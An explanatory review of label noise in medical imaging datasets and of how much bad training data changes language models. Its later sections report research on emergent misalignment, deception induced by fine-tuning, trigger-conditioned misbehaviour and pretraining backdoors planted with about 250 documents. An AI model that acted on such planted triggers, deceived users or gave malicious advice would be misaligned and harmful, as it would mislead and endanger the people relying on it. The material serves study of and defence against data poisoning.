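Ma and colleagues also tested whether class size was the cause. They took a fairly balanced set of tissue images and removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. With 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class of the balanced set. In the unbalanced set it was still better overall, at 88% against 83%, but worse on the small classes. CDR, a method that limits how the network fits wrong labels without discarding any examples, beat ordinary training in every class of both sets.

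More accurate cleaning can help. In 11 tests with wrong labels, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compared removing the highest-loss examples with removing the same number chosen by a more careful audit. About a quarter of the examples removed for high loss had correct labels, compared with 6% of those the audit chose. After retraining, accuracy averaged 85.8% with removal by loss and 90.2% with the audit. These are overall figures, so they could hide drops in accuracy for small groups.

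In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), which used records of 870,514 apps, removing suspect records never raised the model's AUC above its original 0.79, and larger removals did more harm. The paper attributes this partly to the loss of useful examples. The test labels still contained errors, which may have hidden some of the benefit of cleaning.

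Filters that aren't designed to find wrong labels can also remove rare cases. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, examined images for training construction-site robots to detect people. Their software estimated each worker's pose and rejected images where the estimate was uncertain. Kneeling and bending workers made up only about 2% of the remaining images. Four checks suggested that these workers passed the filter at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of everyone else. The true figure is uncertain because nobody had checked the rejected poses by hand. Many of the rejected images may have been usable, since a robot can learn to detect a person without knowing the exact pose. A buyer who sees few examples of one kind of case should therefore ask how many the seller's filter rejected.

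Developers often try to make up for rarity by giving rare examples more weight in training. *CARE* (2026) points out that this also gives more weight to their wrong labels. If each example in a rare class counts ten times as much as usual, each mislabeled example in that class does too.

### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers often report worst-group accuracy alongside the overall average. They split the test set into groups, measure accuracy on each one, and report the lowest result. If each of the 40 sources in dataset B is treated as a group, the model that has learned the bad source's errors has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though it is right on 97.5% of all records.

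Wrong test labels can make this measure rank a worse model above a better one. They can do the same to the average, but by a much smaller margin. If the bad source's test labels are also 80% wrong, the faulty model scores 80% and a perfect model scores 20%. Small groups also make the measure unreliable. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on each of 40 groups, and each group had 20 test records, the lowest score would typically be about 75% by chance alone.

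Group-robust training is meant to improve results for the group on which the model does worst. A common method, GroupDRO, gives extra weight to groups with high loss. When a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, the extra weight could push the model to learn the errors.

Even without that problem, group-robust training may not help with rare cases inside each group. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines rare findings in two collections of chest X-rays. The VinDr-CXR test set had 1,500 images, with only 56 positive cases across five rare findings. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 78,946 images, with 2,889 positive cases across 13 rare findings.

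The researchers first chose thresholds (the cut-off scores for reporting each finding) that maximised F1, a standard measure balancing missed cases against false alarms. For the rare findings, they then chose new thresholds that caught as many cases as possible in the worst-off patient group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct. The table shows results for a model trained with extra weight on findings that were rare within a patient group, which scored the same under both sets of thresholds.

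| Collection and thresholds | Rare findings missed | Missed in worst sex group | Missed in worst age group | Rare-finding alerts per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, standard | 47% | 51% | 63% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR, new | 27% | 16% | 13% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, standard | 87% | 91% | 98% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, new | 74% | 80% | 87% | 19.3 |

The new thresholds reduced misses but produced about three times as many alerts on MIMIC-CXR and eight times as many on VinDr-CXR. Requiring at least 10% of alerts to be correct gave a less extreme result on VinDr-CXR, with 31% of rare findings missed and 18.2 alerts per 100 X-rays.

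GroupDRO alone did not eliminate misses of rare findings. With standard thresholds, it missed 54% of rare findings on VinDr-CXR, compared with 67% for ordinary training. On MIMIC-CXR it did slightly worse than ordinary training, missing 89% compared with 86%, though new thresholds lowered the 89% to 81%. A likely reason GroupDRO fell short is that common findings dominate each patient group's average loss, so a model can miss most of the rare ones without noticeably raising that average.

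The VinDr-CXR figures are rough because each rare finding had only 3 to 19 positive cases. Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) had three. The overall miss rate appears to give all five findings equal weight, so a single atelectasis patient could move it by almost 7 percentage points. The group comparisons are even less reliable because only 49% of the test images had usable information about sex, and age was missing for 69%.

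MIMIC-CXR has far more cases, and even with the new thresholds the model missed about three quarters of the rare findings. Pham and colleagues did not test whether wrong labels contributed to these misses, and a buyer couldn't tell from the miss rates alone.

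## What did re-checking medical image datasets find?

In most large chest X-ray collections, a program produced the labels by searching reports that radiologists had written for other doctors. Radiologists who later compared the labels with the images found many mistakes, far more for some findings than for others. Models trained on these collections also do badly on particular groups of patients, but wrong labels are only one reason, and in the best-known case probably not the main one.

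### How a report becomes a label

*A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, a 2026 paper, lists five collections of between 112,120 and 371,920 X-rays that rely mainly on labels extracted from radiologists' reports. Older extraction programs match keywords and parse grammar using hand-written rules, which are hard to design and not very reliable, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. The program that labelled two of the collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, searches each report for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and must determine whether the radiologist reported each one, ruled it out or was unsure. Each label applies to the whole examination, even if only one of several images shows the problem.

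Rafferty and Rajan (2025) give an example of a labelling error in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. A doctor ordered an X-ray to look for pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a history of lymphoma. The radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the labelling program marked the examination as positive for pneumonia.

Mistakes like this are most likely for findings that radiologists often mention only to rule them out, and they do the most damage to the labels of rare findings. Suppose a program catches every true case of a finding but wrongly marks 2% of the other reports as positive. If 30% of patients have the finding, about 96% of the positive labels are right. If 1% have it, only about 34% are right. The share of all labels that are correct is about 99% in the first case and 98% in the second, so it would not show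 that most of the rare finding's positive labels are wrong.

A finding can also be labeled absent when it is present, because radiologists may leave it out of their report if it makes no difference to the patient's care.

### What radiologists saw when they checked

In 2019 Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, reviewed about 700 images from two public collections. One was ChestXray14, which has 112,120 chest X-rays with labels extracted from reports. For most findings, the share of positive labels that matched the image was 10 to 30 percentage points lower than in the collection's documentation.

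The other collection was MURA, which contains X-rays of bones and joints. Radiologists had marked each examination as normal or abnormal during their ordinary work, so no program had to interpret a report. These labels were more accurate overall, but they were poor for degenerative joint disease, the wear and tear seen in arthritis. Only 60% of cases with visible degenerative disease were labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of fractures and 85% of cases with metal hardware such as plates and screws. Degenerative disease was also the most common of the three, so it accounts for about four fifths of the missing "abnormal" labels across these groups. Some of these omissions may not be mistakes, because a radiologist might reasonably call a worn joint normal for an elderly patient.

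Rafferty and Rajan organised a similar check of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Two radiologists each looked at 240 images, 20 for each of six labels in each dataset, and recorded whether they agreed with the label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first and second radiologist | CheXpert, first and second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
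| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall agreement was between 49% and 59%, but the sample had as many images for rare labels as for common ones, so this range doesn't estimate how many labels are right in the whole collection. Weighting the MIMIC-CXR results by how common each label was in the researchers' own selection of images raises the two agreement figures from 52% and 59% to about 69% and 73%. The weighted figures are still rough because there were only 20 images per label.

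The lung cancer result probably makes the labels look worse than they are. The collections have no lung cancer label, so the researchers used "lung lesion" instead, on a radiologist's advice. A benign nodule would count as a lung lesion but not as lung cancer. The two radiologists also disagreed on about 20% of the images, mostly because one saw nothing wrong or could not make out the problem.

Much of the disagreement, however, seems to come from the extraction program. When at least one radiologist rejected a CheXpert label, the researchers checked the original report by the doctor who first read the X-ray. The report matched the radiologist's view in 64 of 70 cases and the label in only five. The results for MIMIC-CXR were similar.

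### Three models that did worse on some patients

These checks show that label quality is uneven, but not that this unevenness harms models. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, from Adelaide and Stanford, looked for such harm in three medical tasks, alongside their experiments with planted errors in ordinary photographs. They used the term "hidden stratification" for the problem of a labelled class containing unrecorded subgroups on which a model performs very differently.

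#### Worn joints

For MURA, they trained a model on 13,942 cases with the original normal and abnormal labels and tested it on 714 others. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for cases with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Bad labels could explain the lower AUC for degenerative joint disease, but the figures for all three groups make that less clear. The last column shows the share of cases the model detected when the cut-off was low enough for half of the normal cases to be false alarms.

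| Group | Share of abnormal cases | Original label was "abnormal" | Detected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hardware | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 89% |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 80% |

The model did better on metal hardware than on fractures, although hardware had fewer examples and less accurate labels. This is probably because metal shows up as a bright, sharply defined shape, while a fracture can be a faint line. Degenerative disease was the largest group, so rarity can't explain its lower AUC. Wrong labels probably contributed, but the disease is also hard to see, so even perfect labels might not have raised its AUC to the level of the others. The researchers did not train a second model on corrected labels, which they would have needed to do to separate the two effects.

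#### Subtle hip fractures

The hip fracture model, from a project at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, had an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of those a radiologist described as subtle. The labels here were high quality. The model probably did worse on subtle fractures because they are hard to see and made up only 6% of the cases.

There were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The difference in detection rate also depends on the cut-off. AUC, which covers every possible cut-off, did not differ significantly between subtle fractures and fractures overall. A lower cut-off might therefore find some of the missed fractures but cause more false alarms.

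#### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

The chest drain example described earlier comes from the third task, in which the researchers tested an existing model trained on ChestXray14. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When it predicted a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the patient had a drain and 60% of the time if not. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes had noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

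The main fault here is that the drain is a misleading cue, so a model can score well by finding it instead of the collapsed lung. Correcting labels would not solve this, because images of treated collapsed lungs are already correctly labeled "collapsed lung". But the cue may not explain the whole gap. Untreated collapses are often small enough for radiologists to miss, and the researchers believed that images with drains were also labeled more accurately.

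More recent work makes the cue a more convincing explanation. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models pretrained on large image collections, using 4,758 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. A chest tube appeared in 74% of the collapsed-lung images and 11% of the others. A rule that answered "collapsed" if there was a tube and "not collapsed" otherwise would therefore have been right 81% of the time.

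They then compared only the smallest collapses, so that the cases with and without a tube were of similar size. They first trained a simple classifier on each model's features, without changing the models themselves. The best classifier detected about 97% of the small collapses when a tube was present, but none did better than guessing when there was no tube. Fine-tuning the models helped, but the highest detection rate reported without a tube was still only 72%.

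The researchers also had models outline the collapsed area, a task in which a tube gives little help. The best model did poorly on both groups but slightly better on images without a tube, with an overlap score of 0.31 out of 1, compared with 0.25 on images with one. This suggests that the cases without tubes were not simply harder to see.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites earlier work in which other groups found the same pattern in CheXpert and in models that learn by matching images with text, so the problem is not limited to one dataset or one older type of model.

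#### How much each failure matters

The size of a drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how much it could harm patients. The AUC was about as low for degenerative joint disease as for collapsed lungs without a drain, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the low AUC for joint disease was unlikely to matter in practice. Degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent or unexpected, which may be why radiologists had often left it unlabelled.

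An untreated collapsed lung, by contrast, can be fatal. A model that misses these patients could still score well overall, because the test images reflect the usual mix of patients, and a hospital or regulator could approve it based on that score. The hip result probably falls in between. The drop was smaller, but a missed fracture can shift out of place and then need a bigger operation.

### Models and labels that held up

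The drain problem is avoidable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial model that looks for 124 findings. Three chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, with access to each patient's other scans and reports. The researchers measured the model's AUC separately for patients without a drain, those without fractures, those without air under the skin, and those who were not upright during the X-ray. They did this for ordinary collapsed lungs and for tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side.

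The overall AUC was 0.981 for ordinary collapses and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax. The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and they ruled out a drop that large in all eight comparisons. In two of them, including tension pneumothorax without a drain, the model did slightly better than overall.

A likely reason is that the developers had labelled drains as a separate finding in the training data, so the model had to learn to tell a drain from a collapsed lung. Fractures and air under the skin were also among the 124 findings. Patients who were not upright were the only group without their own label, and that group had the largest drop. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

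The corresponding author worked for the company that sells the model, although Oakden-Rayner was a co-author. The test images came from the same population as the training images, which makes good results more likely. Only 65 of the ordinary collapses and 39 of the tension cases had no drain. The study reported only AUC, so it could have missed a problem like the one with subtle hip fractures, where AUC hardly differed but detection at the chosen cut-off did. The study is good evidence that better labelling can protect a model from a misleading cue, but it didn't test whether a model can withstand wrong labels.

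In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at whether wrong labels could explain why a model trained on CheXpert was less accurate for some groups of patients. They work mainly at Stanford, where CheXpert was created. They measured how often eight radiologists disagreed with the majority opinion on the same X-rays. The rate was 9.3% for men and 9.6% for women; 8.8% for younger patients and 10.0% for older ones; and 9.6% for white patients and 8.7% for Asian patients. They concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps in accuracy.

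That conclusion is reasonable for disagreement between readers, but the training labels came from a program that searched reports. Eight radiologists could all agree about an X-ray whose extracted label is wrong. The comparison also leaves out Black patients, although the model's largest gap was between racial groups and the researchers had included Black patients when measuring that gap. It covers only sex, age and race, while Rafferty and Rajan found that label quality varied most between medical findings.

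In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to separate normal areas of breast tissue in mammograms from areas that a radiologist had marked as suspicious. The model's AUC was 0.975 overall and nearly the same in every racial group (0.972 to 0.978) and age group (0.970 to 0.977). But it was 0.914 for architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. The model detected 81% of those areas, compared with 93% of all suspicious areas.

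The researchers had matched the normal and suspicious areas by race and other patient characteristics, which may be why the model performed so evenly across those groups. They did not test whether wrong labels, rarity or subtle features caused the lower score for distortion. A buyer who asked only for results by age and race would have seen almost no problem.

### Do language models produce better labels?

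Developers now often use large language models to read the reports. These models process phrases such as "no sign of" more accurately than older programs, and the evidence so far suggests they make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes still tend to be concentrated in particular findings.

*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check the labels in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The model labeled each of 18 findings as present or absent in 24,434 reports, and its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Agreement was 99.6% for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) but only 79.4% for enlarged lymph nodes, which accounted for about 6% of the labels and almost a third of the disagreements.

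Radiologists then read a sample of the disputed reports. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disputes about lymph nodes and in 72 of 97 about other findings. If the sample is typical, nearly one in five of the original lymph node labels was wrong, compared with about one in 50 for the other findings. Many reports mentioned small lymph nodes without describing them as enlarged, and the original labels for these reports were often positive. These errors could matter for patients because doctors use enlarged lymph nodes to judge how far lung cancer has spread.

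The average improvement was much smaller. On 100 randomly chosen reports, the kappa with the radiologists' labels was 0.923 for the original labels, 0.940 for GPT-5.4 and 0.951 for a majority vote of three language models. GPT-5.4 fell below 0.80 on one of the 18 findings, while the majority vote stayed above 0.80 on all of them. The radiologists worked only from the reports, so the study can't show whether the reports matched the scans. It also didn't test whether the corrected labels lead to better models.

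*Med-AR* (2026) compared seven language models on 1,000 chest X-ray reports and found an average kappa of 0.83 between pairs of models, or 0.87 after combining closely related findings. As with human annotators, high agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes. For the full collection, the researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash because it tended to include more findings than the others. That should catch more rare cases, but it may also add false ones.

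There is less evidence on how these errors affect models trained on the labels. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) used GPT-4o to label X-rays of the arm and hand from their reports. The resulting models were reliable for common bone findings such as fractures. GPT-4o recognised only some of the cases that people had marked as uncertain, though different ways of handling uncertain labels made no significant difference to the models. The researchers did not train a comparison model on human labels, so the effect of GPT-4o's mistakes is unknown.

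The effect on testing is easier to calculate. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease, and a diagnostic model that never made a mistake. They then scored the model against labels that caught every true case but wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill. That adds 900 false positives to the 1,000 real cases. The perfect model flags only the real ones, so it appears to detect just 53% of the disease. (The paper's abstract links this figure to a 5% error rate, but its results section and the arithmetic both give 10%.)

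For rarer findings, a much smaller error rate has the same effect. If 1% of patients have a finding and the labels wrongly mark 1% of the rest as having it, a perfect model will appear to miss about half of the labeled cases. Anyone testing a model on labels like these should therefore have a radiologist check the positive labels for each rare finding.

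## How much bad data does it take to change a language model's behaviour?

No single percentage of bad data is safe for every language model and every kind of behaviour. In one experiment, a quarter of the training answers had to be wrong before a model began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In another, 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training text, were enough to make a model malfunction whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The amount needed depends partly on how much good data shows the model what to do in the same situation, and also on the model, the kind of error and the questions in the test.

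### Narrow errors that spread

An X-ray model trained on bad labels learns to misread X-rays, but a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples can become broadly harmful, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

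Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously absurd advice.

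They then mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000, and tested each model on 44 prompts. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad, which is 1,500 examples. With insecure code it took 75%, or 4,500 examples. The researchers had produced the code data differently from the advice, so code may not be a safer subject in itself. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since other experiments have changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

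An internal sign of misalignment appeared at a lower share of bad data than misaligned answers did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. The feature was substantially more active when 5% of the code or health answers were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment.

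This could give developers an early warning, but the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. A buyer would also need access to the model's internal activity to measure the feature.

### A clean result can depend on the questions

The zero scores may partly reflect which questions the researchers asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model a standard set of questions, then asked them again with an instruction to write the answer inside a code template. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

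| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code template, 20% insecure code | Code template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A buyer who asked only the standard questions would see almost no misalignment, even if 90% of the fine-tuning data were insecure code. With the template, some misalignment appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose surprisingly little, by less than 3 percentage points, as the share of insecure code increased from 20% to 90%.

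Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. The model could distinguish the bad recipes from the rest because they were all for fish, as a model could with mislabelled mammograms that all came from one manufacturer.

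### Smaller doses, shakier thresholds

Some behaviours seem to change with much less bad data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary fine-tuning data and tested whether models under pressure would contradict what they said when asked plainly. With 1% bad data, the honesty scores of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, were 25% and 8% lower than before fine-tuning.

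They also tested for deception and concluded that Qwen became clearly worse with 2% bad data and Llama with about 30%. Those thresholds are less convincing. The percentages fit a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's increase from 18.9% with clean data to 22.8% with 2% bad data is only about seven answers. Llama's rate was 25.7% with clean data and 30.6% with 30% bad data, but only 26.7% with 50%. If the bad data caused the increase, adding more should not have brought the rate back down.

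Standard tests of ability showed almost none of this. Llama scored 69.5% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, after fine-tuning on data with 20% bad medical advice, compared with 69.8% after fine-tuning on clean data.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty when 1–5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. Lowering the share from 50% improved honesty only marginally, so a buyer can't assume that halving the bad data will halve the dishonesty.

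Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find a threshold directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% correct. But the paper gives three conflicting accounts of what happens when 10–25% of the data is bad. The abstract reports a dramatic loss of performance without a loss of moral alignment, the results section describes both effects as insignificant, and the discussion reports a tenfold rise in harmful outputs. These contradictions make the paper an unreliable basis for a buyer's limit on bad data.

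Small misalignment rates can also appear without any bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of this field, describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. After training on scatological tastes, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). Another group had reported 4.0% after fine-tuning on insecure code. A buyer who measures 5% misalignment therefore can't conclude that the training data was bad without a comparison model trained on harmless data of a similar kind. The experiments were not identical, so the similar rates don't show that insecure code is harmless.

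### A fault planted by 250 documents

A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in a model so that it appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used a simple backdoor, which made the models write nonsense after the trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise.

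Planting 100 documents was not enough to establish the fault, but planting 250 was enough at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the effect depended on the share of planted text, the largest model should have been much harder to affect.

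The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, and the fault still appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents. In fine-tuning, planting a different fault took about as many bad examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison between models of different sizes, because only the amount of clean data changed.

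The number varied somewhat. It took more bad examples to produce the fault when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments in the same direction.

Researchers don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for today's leading models, which are far larger, or for more complicated behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the fault would survive the safety training that developers normally do after pretraining. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write faulty code or ignore safety limits than to make them write nonsense. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes newer attacks on models that act as coding agents. These attacks succeeded more often on larger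 models, but the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

### Count and share

A trigger can work with so few examples because it meets no competition. Suppose that n bad examples contain some cue, such as a phrase or a topic, and m good examples contain the same cue. Among the examples with the cue, the bad share is

n / (n + m)

If the phrase appears only in the bad documents, they make up 100% of the examples that contain it, however much other text the dataset contains. The model still needs enough examples to learn to link the phrase to the bad behaviour, which is why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. If the phrase also appeared in 10,000 ordinary documents, the 250 bad ones would make up 2.4% of the examples that contain it.

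A general habit, such as giving sensible advice, comes up in much of the training data. OpenAI's mixture with 25% bad health advice contained 1,500 bad answers and 4,500 good answers on the same subject. Adding more good answers of that kind should weaken the effect of the bad ones, so the share of bad data is a more natural measure here than the number of bad examples.

The evidence for this second half of the explanation is weaker. For example, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted text could make a model favour one of two competing names. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, favoured that name 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data. Its preference rose with the share of planted text, and later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions removed much of the increase.

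| Share of planted text | Increase in preference | Increase left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

In a dataset of fixed size, the number of bad examples rises with their share, so neither results like these nor those from OpenAI's mixtures can show which one matters. The preference also shifted at tiny shares, probably because few other documents compared the two names.

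Overall quality seems to decline gradually, without a threshold. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining text with corrupted text and measured perplexity on clean text, where a higher figure means worse predictions. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In the simplest theory a equals 2, so a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted values were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and over the course of training. A limit that suits one model may therefore not suit another, and a buyer has to decide how much loss is acceptable, since the formula has no point below which the damage is zero.

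### Medical misinformation

False information about one medical topic falls somewhere between a rare trigger and a general habit. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical articles into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that this took 2,000 articles and that the model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

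NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says that the most popular open-source tests did not identify the corrupted models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, also reports that scores on standard language tests stayed the same. Vaccines are probably only a small part of what such tests cover.

The false articles made up only 0.001% of the whole collection, but a larger share of its text about vaccines. If the collection had 10 million other tokens about vaccines, for example, the false articles would make up about 9% of the text on that subject. A small random sample of the whole collection would still be very unlikely to contain any of them.

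Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to the review, about 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

### When more clean data makes a fault worse

Adding clean data usually weakens the effect of bad data or leaves it unchanged, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it made the effect much stronger. In one, they added a small white patch to 500 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". A network trained on these and on correctly labelled images of other digits classified 9.8% of those other digits as 7 when a patch was present. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

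If every image of a 0 to 4 in the training data has a patch and the label "7", the network could learn to predict "7" from either the digit or the patch. Adding clean images of the same digits with their correct labels rules out the digit alone, leaving the patch as the signal for "7".

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The sequences contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself even through unrelated text. They then trained a second copy on these "bad" sequences, sometimes adding "clean" ones that the original model had written for other users. With enough clean sequences, the second copy answered Michael in German and everyone else in English.

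To explain this, they propose a formula for the strength of the learned trait, L, from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + q × g))

Here b is the number of bad examples, g is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

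| Bad examples | Clean examples | L, from the formula | Answers to Michael in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 4% at most |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

The close match doesn't test the formula, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. But the formula does explain why both the number and the share of bad examples matter. However much clean data there is, L can't exceed 1 / (1 + c/b), so with 100 bad examples it stays near 0.06. In the experiment, Qwen needed about 500 bad examples to learn the trait. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest with 30% bad examples and disappeared at 0% and 100%.

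The formula doesn't cover every case. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 bad examples alone. The clean data also had to resemble the bad data. When the researchers replaced all the clean number sequences with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

Earlier experiments on diluting bad data had mixed results, and not every trigger works when the share of bad data is tiny. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which a backdoor meant to work on any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was bad.

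A buyer who fine-tunes a model on a suspicious slice alone could therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the slice is harmless. The fault might appear only after the buyer adds similar clean records from other sources. Clarke and colleagues suggest that removing templates or tags that identify a supplier before mixing the data might prevent this, but they have not tested it.

### How easily the change reverses

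Emergent misalignment can be easy to undo, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure coding answers, then on correct ones. After a few hundred correct answers at most (the paper variously says 120, 200 and "a few hundred"), only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, though the model was then more likely to write insecure code than after training on correct code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal levels even after longer training.

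Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. About 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, rising to 0.41% with the code template. That is a large improvement, but a model that never saw insecure code gave no misaligned answers on the same test.

Later training can also bring the problem back. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers alternated between good and bad fine-tuning data and found that they could misalign a repaired model again. A buyer who fine-tunes a repaired model on new data should therefore repeat the tests, including prompts that resemble the original bad examples.

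## How can a behaviour be traced to training examples?

The experiments on language models started with bad data and measured its effects. A developer or auditor usually starts with a model that does something wrong and has to find out which training examples caused it. Data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. They pick out planted errors very well in some tests and barely better than chance in others.

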